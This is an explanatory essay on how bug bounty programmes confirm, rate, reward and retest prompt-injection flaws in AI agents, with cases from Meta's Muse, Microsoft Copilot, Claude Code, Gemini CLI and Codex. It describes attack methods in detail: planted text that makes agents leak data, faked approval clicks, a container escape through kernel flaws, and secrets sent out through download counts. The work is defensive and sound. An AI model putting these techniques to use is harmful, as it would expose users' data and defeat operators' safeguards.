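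Attackers who can adapt succeed far more often. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each. The stronger of its two versions succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1, including those that the older model answered. When Anthropic switched on its injection probes, which inspect incoming content before the model acts on it, the rate fell to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. A vendor could truthfully report that result as 13% of attempts or 90% of scenarios, so anyone who quotes a rate should say which it counts. Anthropic considers this test easier for attackers than real life, since a criminal can't normally practise on the exact task for so long.

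Agents that operate a computer through its screen have become much better at resisting prompt injection. VentureBeat reported that in one test in February 2026, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In September's test, only two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. The scenarios may differ, so the comparison is inexact. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test.

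Human attackers had more success earlier in the year. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that participants in the public competition made over 271,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for the most robust model to 8.5% for the weakest. An attack counted as a success only if it caused a harmful action and hid it from the user. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which helped them refine their wording.

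These rates are averages over many attacks, but OpenAI's rule applies to each attack separately, so an individual attack could still reach 50% when the average is low. A low average suggests that such attacks are becoming rarer. As models and safeguards improve, a fixed threshold will exclude a growing share of the attacks that still work, including some that a patient criminal could try on thousands of people.

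### A leak or an invention?

An attack can also seem to work when it hasn't, because models can generate false information. Microsoft excludes reports in which Copilot only appears to run a researcher's code. To show that the code ran, the researcher needs an effect outside the conversation, such as a new file or a server log entry. Private information that appears in a chat is harder to assess, because an invented bank balance looks the same as a real one.

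In November 2026, Reuters reported on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted behaviour by Muse, the company's personal agent. The Straits Times carried the story under the headline *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*. Muse regularly messaged one employee about weather and tides for fishing. One day it added that he had $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that it was sending him somebody else's details. Meta's spokesperson said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, which the company had already addressed. Reuters could not establish whether the employee or the spokesperson was right.

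The amounts alone are weak evidence of a leak. There are only a million possible balances below $10,000, counted to the cent, and people had downloaded Muse more than ten million times. If Meta searched its users' data for one of the two figures, it might well find a match by coincidence. Finding both figures in a single user's accounts would be much stronger evidence.

Meta could probably settle the matter from its logs. An investigator would start with the context the harness assembled before Muse wrote the message. If the balances are in it, they came from a tool, a stored memory or another account, and the logs should show which. If they aren't, the model probably invented them, but the investigator would still have to rule out a delivery error, in which Muse wrote the message for another user and Meta's systems sent it to the wrong person. Other employees received what looked like replies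 to questions they had never asked, which would fit such an error, although the model could also have invented those questions. To check, somebody at Meta would have to search other users' conversations for the same text, so only a few authorised staff should do it.

In another complaint from the same story, Muse reminded an employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that she had never knowingly connected to Muse. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Reuters then worked with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group, to repeat the behaviour. Muse read Signal messages on an Android phone and on an Apple laptop, where it used screenshots and accessibility tools. The same request failed on an iPhone. So the sister's message was probably real and sent to the employee herself, and the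 problem was a permission she didn't know she had given. A triager who assumed that every strange message from Muse was a hallucination would have missed this.

Bounty hunters can avoid most of this doubt by putting a random dummy secret in the victim's test account. A model has roughly one chance in five quintillion of guessing a random string of twelve letters and digits. The string must not appear in the attacker's own prompts, in the planted text or in an earlier chat, because the model could copy it from there. Bounty hunters should then change the string and repeat the attack in a new conversation. If the agent outputs the new string, it is reading the victim's account.

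Ordinary users who see a stranger's data have no such string and can't inspect the logs, so a programme should not reject their reports for lacking proof that only the company can obtain. If the programme concludes that the model made up the data, it should tell the reporter which records it checked. In the fishing enthusiast's case, Meta would say whether either balance appeared anywhere in its systems before Muse sent the message.

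## Rating severity and setting the reward

After a company confirms that an attack works, it rates the attack's severity, which largely determines the reward. Microsoft looks up its ratings for AI flaws in a table of outcomes, while GitLab and many others calculate a CVSS score. Both methods work for rating the planted review in the online shop, but neither accounts for how many customers it could hurt.

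### Rating by outcome

In its current severity table, Microsoft bases ratings on what the attacker gains and what the victim has to do. A prompt injection is Critical, the highest rating, if it lets the attacker take another user's data or perform privileged actions for that user without any interaction. If the attack needs some interaction, such as one or more clicks, it is Important, one level lower. If the attacker can only influence the output, the table gives no rating. Content problems such as hate speech or false election information are only classed as in or out of scope for investigation.

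Under this table, the planted review is Critical if the shop's chatbot sends the customer's address to the attacker without asking. It is Important if the customer has to approve the message first. If the review only makes the chatbot praise one seller's kettles, it has no severity.

The table also covers attacks that extract information from a model by querying it. Microsoft rates extracting another user's confidential input this way as Important, and copying a confidential model as Critical. If the attacker gets the data another way, such as through a badly configured storage account, Microsoft uses its older classification for online services. That classification would also cover the shop's missing ownership check, even though a chatbot exposed it. Microsoft introduced the AI table in 2023 and described it as an update to the older classification, which already covered many of the flaws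 an AI system can have.

A triager can apply this table in minutes, without first deciding whether prompt injection is itself a vulnerability. The phrase "no user interaction" is harder to apply, because somebody has to ask the chatbot about the kettle before it reads the review, and a strict triager could count that question as interaction. Microsoft apparently doesn't, since it rated EchoLeak Critical even though the attack worked only after the victim asked Copilot something that led it to the attacker's email. That seems right, because a person using the product normally has no chance to notice an attack and refuse.

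According to Rankiteo's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Steal Data*, Microsoft gave its maximum severity to SearchLeak, a chain of three weaknesses that exposed emails and files after the victim clicked a single link. Under Microsoft's table, it would be rated Important. Rankiteo's account is second-hand and could be wrong about the rating. But Microsoft calls its table a guideline and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, which may explain the higher rating, since the SearchLeak link pointed to a Microsoft domain that most people would trust.

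### The planted review under CVSS

CVSS turns each choice about a flaw into a fixed number and combines the numbers. In version 3.1, if the damage stays within the vulnerable component, the formula has two parts:

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

The first line covers the attack vector (AV), attack complexity (AC), privileges required (PR) and user interaction (UI). The second covers the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

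Suppose anyone can post a review at the shop without an account. The attacker works over the network (0.85), with low complexity (0.77), no privileges (0.85) and no interaction from the victim (0.85), so exploitability is 3.89. If the triager counts the stolen address as a high loss of confidentiality (0.56) and sees no other damage, the impact is 3.60. The sum is 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5. The table lists each score with its vector, the standard shorthand for these choices.

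| The planted review at the shop | CVSS 3.1 vector | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot sends the address without any victim action | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N | 7.5 | High |
| The customer must click to approve | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N | 6.5 | Medium |
| No click, but attack complexity is high | AV:N/AC:H/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N | 5.9 | Medium |
| High complexity and a click | AV:N/AC:H/PR:N/UI:R/S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N | 5.3 | Medium |

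The scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. A triager who considers one delivery address a low loss of confidentiality would cut the 7.5 to 5.3. Another might count the unwanted message to the seller as a small loss of integrity, which would raise the score to 8.2. Professionals also disagree about real flaws. Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 and the NVD scored it at 7.5, mainly because Microsoft judged that the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component.

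None of these fields records how often the attack works. Suppose one planted review succeeds in 90% of conversations and another in 2%. A triager could mark the weaker one as high complexity, although CVSS reserves that setting for attacks that depend on conditions outside the attacker's control. The complexity field has only two settings, so attacks that work 2% and 40% of the time would probably get the same score. The weaker review is still dangerous because it has another chance to work every time a customer asks about the kettle.

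The formula doesn't account for the agent's reach either. An attacker who exploits the shop's missing ownership check can request any order, one number after another, and succeeds every time. That flaw scores 6.5 because the attacker has to log in first. The planted review scores 7.5, though it reaches only customers who ask about one product. Its score would be the same at a shop with 300 customers as at one with 30 million. If the chatbot later gained a refund tool, the score would stay at 7.5 until somebody demonstrated a theft of money.

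This is partly deliberate. The standard describes the base score as a measure of severity, and organisations are expected to assess the risk to their own systems separately. A bounty programme that sets rewards by the base score alone leaves out that risk assessment.

Version 4.0 of CVSS, which AWS used for its AgentCore flaw, handles the victim's role better. It separates passive interaction, where the victim just uses the product, such as by asking about a kettle, from active interaction, where the victim does something deliberate, such as pressing "allow" on a security notice. It also rates harm to other systems separately, which helps when damage spreads from an agent to a connected tool. It still has no field for the attack's success rate or the number of victims.

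### OWASP's scoring proposal

OWASP has tried to bring the agent itself into the calculation. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), in the version 0.5 draft from 2025, rates an agent on ten traits, including its autonomy, its use of tools, its memory and its unpredictability. Each trait gets 0, 0.5 or 1, so an agent's total runs from 0 to 10. The draft then combines this with the flaw's CVSS score:

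AIVSS = (CVSS score + agent total) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier

The multiplier reflects how far attackers have got with exploiting the flaw, and at most it is 1.

Averaging can lower the score of a serious flaw. Suppose the shop's chatbot, which has three tools and little independence, has a total of 4. A planted review with a CVSS score of 7.5 then gets at most 5.75. The proposal exists because agents can make a flaw worse, but here the agent lowers the score. Averaging can also raise the score of a trivial flaw (CVSS 2.0) to 5.5 if the agent is very autonomous and has a total of 9. A revised formula could avoid the first problem by letting the traits only raise the CVSS score.

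A harder problem to work around is that the traits describe the agent rather than the reported flaw. If the shop has ten open reports about the same chatbot, all ten get the same trait total, which doesn't help the triager decide which to fix first. The trait for unpredictability has a similar weakness. It raises the score because the model's behaviour varies, but it doesn't distinguish an attack that works nine times in ten from one that works twice in a hundred.

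The list of traits is more useful before a company launches an agent, when it can remind the team that a new tool or a longer memory will make every later flaw more serious. For bounty reports, a simpler approach is to keep the CVSS score and write the missing facts beside it. An entry such as "7.5; worked in 11 of 20 runs; affects anyone who asks about the product; can read orders and message sellers" tells an engineer how reliably the attack works, whom it affects and what it allows, which a single number can't convey.

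### What the programmes pay for

Most vendors publish their maximum awards, which show the harms each one worries about most. In October 2025, Google offered $20,000 for a rogue action by one of its top-tier products and $15,000 for the theft of sensitive data. Bonuses for quality and novelty could raise an award to $30,000. Lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment earned at most $5,000 before bonuses.

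Microsoft bases rewards for flaws in its consumer Copilot on the type of flaw as well as its severity. According to its April 2026 programme page, a high-quality report of a Critical flaw earns $30,000 for code injection, $20,000 for improper access control, $12,000 for information disclosure and $8,000 for "inference manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection.

A missing permission check can earn two and a half times as much as a planted email, even if both expose the same mailbox and both are rated Critical. The gap is defensible because researchers can produce new injections more easily than new access-control flaws, and a company that paid the same for each might spend its budget on rewordings of the same attack. But the victim loses the same mail either way, and Microsoft's severity table was designed to rate that loss. The gap also gives researchers a reason to argue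 about how a report is classified. A theft by planted text is arguably also information disclosure, and that classification adds $4,000 to the award. Microsoft reduces the problem by paying the highest award for which a report qualifies.

Most of these awards are halved if the attack requires the victim to click, because the flaw is then rated Important instead of Critical. Poor report quality reduces the award even more. A low-quality report of an injection that needs no click earns $2,000, half the $4,000 paid for a high-quality report of one that does.

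0DIN bases its payments on what the attacker makes the application do. In April 2026 it offered $1,000 to $5,000 for unauthorised reading, $2,500 to $7,500 for writing and $5,000 to $15,000 for execution, which includes network requests to a server the attacker controls. Attackers often use such requests to send out stolen data, so a researcher who makes an agent read a private file and send it out has a claim to both the reading and execution categories.

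Meta has offered far more for access to private user data than for triggering actions. Its payout guidelines from August 2026, before Muse launched, contain a list that appears to cover its AI features. In that list, Meta set maximum payouts of $130,000 for access to private user content, $30,000 for sensitive internal data, $20,000 for triggering dangerous actions or changing sensitive data, and $5,000 for "prompt smuggling", a term whose meaning is unclear. Meta's triagers deduct from these maximums for each mitigating factor.

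| Programme and date | Theft of one user's data through a hijacked agent | Highest listed award for a single finding |
|---|---|---|
| Google, AI programme, October 2025 | $15,000 in top-tier products, before bonuses | $20,000 for a rogue action, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Microsoft, consumer Copilot, April 2026 | Up to $8,000 as prompt injection, or $12,000 as information disclosure | $30,000 for code injection or unsafe handling of stored objects |
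| 0DIN, April 2026 | Up to $5,000 as reading | $15,000 for execution |
| Meta, likely AI list, August 2026 | Up to $130,000 | $130,000 for private user content |
| Meta, Muse, September 2026 | Up to $130,000 | $300,000 |

The mailbox theft is both a data leak and an unauthorised action, since the assistant has to send the mail somewhere. Google and 0DIN would pay more for the action, while Meta would pay more for the leak. A researcher should describe both effects in the report, because a triager who sees only one may choose the lower-paying category.

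A published maximum is a poor guide to what most people earn, and a high severity score doesn't guarantee a large reward. A flaw rated 9.4 has earned as little as $100. The shop doesn't need a reward table as long as Microsoft's. It could pay one amount for harm to a single customer and several times as much when the attacker can choose any customer, whatever label the flaw gets. The missing ownership check would then earn more than the planted review, a result that CVSS scores alone would not have produced.

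### Muse and its awards

Muse, Meta's personal agent, is the best case for studying actual payments because Meta has published the total and some individual awards. Meta structures the rewards around how Muse contains an attack.

Each user's Muse has its own virtual machine, a software-defined computer on Meta's servers. Sheasha describes two separate areas in it. The agent and the user's working files sit in a container, a closed-off space with its own file system and a restricted set of system calls. Someone who gains full control inside the container still has no special rights over the rest of the machine. Outside the container, Meta keeps the services it expects attackers to target, including models that inspect the main model's inputs and outputs.

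Everything the agent sends externally must pass through Sentinel, a gate that also sits outside the container. According to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, Sentinel halts risky actions such as payments, purchases and emails until the user confirms them. An attacker who fools the model should therefore still have to get past Sentinel, and one who takes over the whole machine should reach only one user.

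The largest award is for a virtual machine escape, a flaw that lets an attacker break out of one user's machine. UNN's *Vulnerability was discovered in Meta's Muse AI agent before launch* puts the award at $300,000. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reported that one such flaw could have given a Muse user access to sensitive internal databases. UNN adds that several teams worked nights and weekends to fix the flaws before launch, and that the matter reached Mark Zuckerberg.

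By 2 November 2026, Meta had paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings from more than 630 submissions, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. About one submission in ten was valid, and the average award was nearly $19,000. The five awards Meta described raise the average because they total $531,000. The other 59 findings earned an average of about $11,300.

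| Award | What the researcher found | Did the attack mislead the model? |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | Requests from outside could pass an authentication check on test machines | No |
| $90,000 | A web page imitated messages from Muse's browsing tool and got the agent to do things its safeguards should have blocked | Yes |
| $90,000 | Specially formatted text got past a filter that hides one-time passcodes in emails | No, it beat the filter |
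| $50,000 | A malicious Android app could open the attacker's page in a privileged window and perhaps obtain its credentials | No |
| $1,000 | Someone with access to a Mac could misuse the updater to run code with the app's privileges | No |

The $300,000 flaw was a classic failure of access control. A service on the test machines trusted any web request that carried a certain header (a line of information attached to the request), because only a local proxy, a program that relays requests, was supposed to add it. When Meta moved the system, a second proxy was added, and outside requests could then carry the header too. The researcher used this to reach conversations and access tokens on machines that Meta's employees were using to test Muse, about four months before its launch.

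Meta paid more than three times as much for a flaw that exposed its own staff as for one that could have hijacked a customer's agent. CVSS would not explain the difference, because both flaws would have the same base score of 7.5 if each exposes confidential data over the network without the victim's help.

The difference in reach better explains the gap between the awards. Exploiting the authentication flaw didn't depend on how a model responded or on a victim opening a page, and a single mistake in shared infrastructure gave access to many machines. If the flaw had remained until September, it might have exposed every customer. The hijacking works on one person at a time, and only if that person's agent opens the malicious page. Meta's limit for an injection that affects one user is $130,000, so the $90,000 award was about 70% of the maximum. eWEEK notes that Meta hasn't disclosed how many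 test machines were exposed or what the stolen tokens could do, so outsiders can't check whether the actual harm justified the top award.

The award was only $1,000, probably because the attacker first needed access to the victim's computer. Someone with that access can read most of the victim's files without Muse.

### The flaw that Meta downgraded

On 25 September 2026, The Information reported on another Muse flaw, which an outside researcher had submitted through the bounty programme. The flaw could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine and the emails and files stored there. Meta first classified it as "SEV-2", the third-highest of five levels on its internal incident scale, according to *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

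Meta then lowered the rating to SEV-3. A spokesperson confirmed the change and said the first rating was a mistake, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*. The attacker had to get the user to ask Muse about a link to a compromised page, for example to summarise it. The user then had to select "allow" on a prompt that contained a security notice.

The argument for the downgrade is that the attack needs the victim's cooperation, so fewer people will fall for it. Microsoft's ratings and CVSS both reflect the same reasoning. However, an incident level is not a bounty rating, and neither report gives the size of the award.

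Meta also decided to make the warning more prominent, which is sensible but hard to reconcile with the downgrade. If the old notice was easy to miss, many users would have selected "allow" without understanding it, and the first rating may have been more accurate. Meta could settle this by publishing how many people refused the old prompt and how many refuse the new one.

### A chain with nothing to approve

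Two months later, the security firm NebuSec showed that a malicious web page could get into a user's machine with no prompt. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that the attack could copy a user's conversations and stored memories to an outside server, and alter them. An attacker could therefore change Muse's record of what its user had told it.

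The attack combined several flaws. Muse uses a built-in browser to produce PDFs. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* explains that NebuSec had Muse export a malicious page as a PDF, and the page ran the attacker's code inside the agent's container. A known weakness in how Sentinel handled outgoing requests then let the data out. NebuSec used flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to escape from the container and take full control of the virtual machine, including the stored credentials and Sentinel itself. NebuSec did not reach the underlying server or anyone else's machine.

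NebuSec published the work on 20 November and says Meta had already fixed all the flaws. According to The Hacker News, Meta has neither confirmed this nor commented. Neither account mentions an award.

This attack would be Critical under Microsoft's table, since the attacker gets another user's data without the user clicking anything. Meta's rewards are harder to apply. The harm is confined to one user, which suggests the $130,000 limit, but that limit is for prompt injection, and the browser flaw may not have required misleading the model. NebuSec broke out of the container but stayed inside the virtual machine, so the attack isn't a virtual machine escape either.

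Triagers can easily underrate a chain like this one if they score each flaw separately. The browser flaw gives an attacker control of a container that Meta already assumes may be hostile. The kernel flaws are useful only to someone who can already run code there. Each flaw could look moderate on its own, but together they expose everything a user has given to Muse. CVSS guidance allows analysts to score a whole chain, and a programme should base its reward on the whole chain too. Otherwise researchers earn more by submitting four separate reports than by showing engineers how the flaws fit together.

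### How much an approval click should count

The downgraded flaw and NebuSec's chain both began with a malicious page, and the most important difference for their ratings is whether the user had to press "allow". Under CVSS 3.1, a required click lowers the planted review's score by one point, from high to medium. Microsoft halves the award when a click is required. Both reductions are based on the assumption that a fair number of people will refuse.

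People sometimes heed browser warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (2013), by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, examined more than 25 million warnings shown in everyday use. Firefox users continued past about a tenth of the warnings about malware and phishing, and Chrome users past about a quarter. But Chrome users clicked through 70% of the warnings about a site's encryption, compared with a third for Firefox users. The two browsers had different users as well as different warning screens, so the design may not explain the whole gap.

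Agents ask for permission much more often than browsers show warnings, and usually for something the user wanted. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of those prompts concerned ordinary steps in a task the user had set and were right to approve. The figure doesn't measure how many people would approve a harmful request that appeared among a hundred harmless ones, but it does show that users get a lot of practice at approving requests.

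How much an approval screen should lower the rating depends on how often customers approve the harmful message. Suppose a thousand customers ask the shop's chatbot about the kettle, and the planted review triggers the message in half of the conversations. Without an approval screen, 500 customers have their addresses leaked. If customers approve the message as readily as Claude Code's users approve their prompts, the number is still 465, and the screen should barely lower the rating. If they react as browser users did to malware warnings, the number falls to between 50 and 125, and a lower rating is fair.

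More confirmation prompts won't necessarily help. Mathrubhumi notes that an agent which needs approval for every payment or message can work only as fast as its user responds, so people have to choose between safety and convenience. Someone who uses Muse to answer thirty emails a day will confirm thirty messages a day, and may then approve a harmful one out of habit. A confirmation screen that protects a cautious new user in the first week may do little by the third month.

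The shop's scope separates approval screens that describe the action accurately from those that hide it, and the severity rating can use the same distinction. An accurate screen should lower the rating only if users see it rarely enough that they still read it.

When the answer isn't obvious, the shop can test it by asking volunteers to shop with the assistant for an hour, using invented addresses, and including one plainly harmful request among the normal ones. If most volunteers approve it, the engineers should treat the flaw as one that needs no click, whatever its published score.

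The triager also needs to find out whether the harness or the model writes the text on the screen. If the harness fills in the recipient and the data from the actual tool call, the customer sees what will happen. If the model writes the description, planted text may be able to change it, so that the customer reads about a delivery update while the assistant sends an address to a stranger. In that case, the customer's click shouldn't lower the rating at all, however carefully they read the screen.

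## Judging the fix and repeat reports

Suppose the shop has paid the bounty for the planted-review report, and an engineer says the fix is live. The triager puts the original review on the hidden test page and asks about the kettle, and the chatbot no longer sends the address. This shows only that one piece of text failed once, although repeating the attack once would have been a good test of a fix for the customer-number flaw.

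How much more the triager has to test depends on what the engineer changed. The table lists the options from weakest to strongest.

| Fix | At the shop | What to retest | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed prompt | Tell the chatbot to ignore instructions in reviews | New wordings from someone who knows about the change | Those attackers failed with the effort they made |
| Trained model or classifier | Train the model to resist planted text, or screen reviews with a second model | New wordings, plus ordinary reviews and questions | The same, and that the chatbot still does its job |
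| Approval step | Ask the customer before any message goes out | Whether software can skip, fake or reuse the approval | The customer gets a chance to refuse |
| Permission check in the harness | Block order details from going to a seller not involved in the order | The forbidden call, sent straight to the harness through every tool that can send data | The harness refuses the call, whatever the model does |
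| Removal of the tool or secret | Take away the messaging tool | Whether another tool or a forgotten password does the same job | The attack has nothing left to use |

### Attackers who adapt

Most triagers won't make enough runs to find out whether the original review still works. If it fails 20 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 straight failures. An attacker can also switch to a different review, which these runs don't test.

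*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much rewriting an attack improves its chance of success. For most of the 12 published defences it tested, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero, but those figures came largely from fixed lists of known attacks or from weak automated ones. When attackers could see the result of each attempt, change the text and try again, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

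Some defences change the prompt, for example by marking which text the model should trust or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks beat these defences as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist planted instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Of four filters that screen text for attacks, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time.

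The attacker in the filter tests could see how confident the filter was about each attempt, which a criminal normally can't. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker learned only whether an attack had worked, and had six rounds to improve the text. On an agent running a small OpenAI model, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 28% of the rewritten ones succeeded. Agents also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks with PIGuard, so a retest needs ordinary questions too.

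Filters are still worth having because they stop unskilled attackers cheaply. Meta, for example, used a classifier to fix the Muse injection that earned $90,000. But a vendor that has added a filter should not tell the researcher that the weakness is gone.

Newer models resist planted text much better, but how well they resist still depends on the attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker built from 16 AI agents that work in teams, share notes and copy one another's best attempts. The researchers ran it on 100 scenarios and counted how many times the defending model resisted the attack.

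| Attacking model and number of tries | Gemini 3.7 Flash survived | Gemini 4 Argon survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, 150 tries | 82% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 150 tries | 31% | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 320 tries | 6% | 66% |

If Google had tested Gemini 4 Argon only with the weaker attacker, it would have recorded a perfect score. The figures are for the model alone, because the researchers switched off the defences around it. The attacker's goals were also harmless, such as getting an agent to record a health reading while it booked a tutor, so a model couldn't rely on recognising a dangerous request.

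An attack may also fail because the attacker was weak rather than because the defence is strong. *RAISED* (2026) describes a method for training models to resist planted text. Its developers tested it with an automated attacker, but in most set-ups the attacker never succeeded and so had nothing to learn from. They did not count this as evidence that the defence can withstand an adaptive attacker. A vendor should be as careful with a failed retest, and record who ran it, how many tries they had and what feedback they received.

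The original researcher is a good person to test the fix. In one comparison by Nasr and colleagues, automated search broke 69% of the scenarios, while human attackers collectively broke all of them. The shop could pay the researcher to spend a day trying to break the repaired chatbot, whether or not they succeed.

### Testing approvals, permissions and removals

An approval step offers no protection if software can fake the approval. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Claude waited for a click before running one of nine built-in tasks, but didn't check that a person had clicked. Any other browser extension could fake the click and make Claude read the user's email. A triager should therefore try to trigger the action with software instead of a real click.

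Approvals can also last too long or come too late. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes how, in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, approving a folder once also approved every later change to its files, by any contributor. All three vendors closed Mindgard's February 2026 reports without treating this as a bug. In September, according to Hyrax, Manifold disclosed a way to make Claude Code run a malicious command at startup, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic had already blocked a related route, so a retest of that route alone would have passed.

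Permission checks are easier to test because they don't depend on wording. The shop's engineer can send the forbidden call straight to the harness, as when confirming the report, then repeat the test for every other way data can leave, such as a link or an image in an answer.

The evidence for these checks is encouraging but limited. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, a system that compares each tool call with a set of rules outside the model. Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed specifically to beat it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. However, they tested only one small model and one hand-written attack template. Ma and colleagues' stronger attacker succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, compared with 52.4% against the same agent without a defence.

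Rules outside the model stop only what they forbid, and some requests make it hard to write strict ones. A user who asks an agent to do everything on a to-do page lets anyone who can edit that page choose what the agent does. Ma and colleagues' attacks against PIGuard succeeded 54% of the time on requests like that, but only 17% when the user had spelled out the whole task. Progent kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of request, but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by up to seven percentage points. CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from, gave the best protection overall but usually reduced task completion the most.

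Removing a tool or a secret is the strongest fix, but also the least popular because it takes away a feature that somebody wanted. Developers can sometimes remove only the dangerous part. For example, the Frontier Model Forum mentions agents with a "logged out" mode, which works without the user's credentials. The retest has to confirm that the secret is gone, because developers sometimes only hide it.

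### Novee's findings at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

In July 2026, Novee Security, which builds AI agents for security testing, published findings that show how a series of careful fixes can still leave a weakness open. Its researcher Elad Meged attacked coding agents in the vendors' own public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The vendors had set up workflows that start an agent when an outsider posts a bug report or proposes a change. These workflows hold passwords and keys, and the agent runs without a person approving each step.

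Anthropic's workflow for Claude Code had 23 checks for dangerous commands. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, summarises three successive ways around its defences:

- A check treated part of a permitted command as harmless text, but the program that received it treated the same text as the name of another program to run. Anthropic removed the agent's general access to the command line.
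- The agent could still run some reading commands without approval, and Meged used them to get at secrets. Anthropic patched that too.
- The agent could also fetch pages from certain websites without asking. One of them lets anyone publish files and shows how often people download each one. Planted text could make the agent fetch files in a pattern that spelled out a secret, which the attacker then read from the public counts.

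The last flaw received a medium severity score of 6.0, and Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.163, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), a record in a public database of open-source flaws. The corresponding GitLab advisory credits Novee.

In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged says Anthropic's fixes weren't lazy and each one closed the hole he had reported. But "the patch itself would tell us where the boundary had moved", so he knew where to look next. Anthropic's 23 checks were in the harness, which is normally a strong place for a defence. They failed because they tested whether a command looked dangerous, and attackers can change how a command looks almost as easily as they can reword a review.

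Two other teams had reported flaws in the same workflow. RyotaK, who describes one of them in *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026), contacted Anthropic in January. Anthropic fixed the main problem within four days, kept strengthening the workflow through the spring and paid $4,800, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action*.

Microsoft (2026) reported the other on 29 April. Anthropic had removed secrets from the environment in which the agent ran commands, but the agent's file-reading tool worked outside that environment and could still find Anthropic's API key, the password the workflow uses to call the model. On 5 May, Anthropic blocked the tool from opening some sensitive system files. The block is a real permission check but a narrow one, because the key stayed where it was and another tool might still reach it. A stronger design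 would keep the key in a separate service, much as Meta's Muse never gives its agent real credentials.

Google had a similar problem with hidden secrets. Gemini CLI ran commands in a process that wasn't given the keys but could read them from its parent. The operator's list of permitted commands should have prevented this, but Gemini CLI didn't enforce it. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces Google's advisory of 24 April, which rates the problem 10.0, the maximum. According to the advisory, Gemini CLI trusted any folder it worked in during automated runs, including settings files that an outsider might have written. It also ignored detailed limits on which commands the agent could run when the operator had switched on automatic approval.

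Google changed both rules for everyone. Automated runs now need explicit permission to trust a folder, and the limits on commands apply even with automatic approval. The change broke some customers' workflows, which a narrow patch would have avoided. It also left some of the work to customers. A hurried operator can restore trust in the folder by changing one setting, without first following Google's advice on securing the workflow. The operator would still keep part of the fix's benefit, because the limits on commands would still apply.

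At OpenAI, two stages of a Codex workflow shared a folder. The first stage read text from outsiders and had few powers. Planted text could make it write a file of instructions, which the more powerful second stage loaded as trusted. OpenAI separated the stages and documented the file as untrusted input. Underhill (2026) notes in *Black Hat 2026* that other organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable. AWS's repair was limited in the same way, because it protected the company's managed service but left the shortcut in Strands.

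In all three products, one component classified something as safe, and a later component with more power relied on that classification. Meged recommends checking again at the point of use. A command that only reads a file may be safe by itself but unsafe if the next step publishes the result, so a retest should follow the agent's output to its final destination.

### Paying for each bypass

Anthropic paid Meged in every round, which he thinks was right. But he objects that a bounty pays for one specific bug, so a company can pay generously each time and still treat each report as an isolated problem. He argues that this sends a "perverse signal" that the matter is closed when the underlying weakness remains. He prefers the approach of Google, which described its fix as a change to the trust model.

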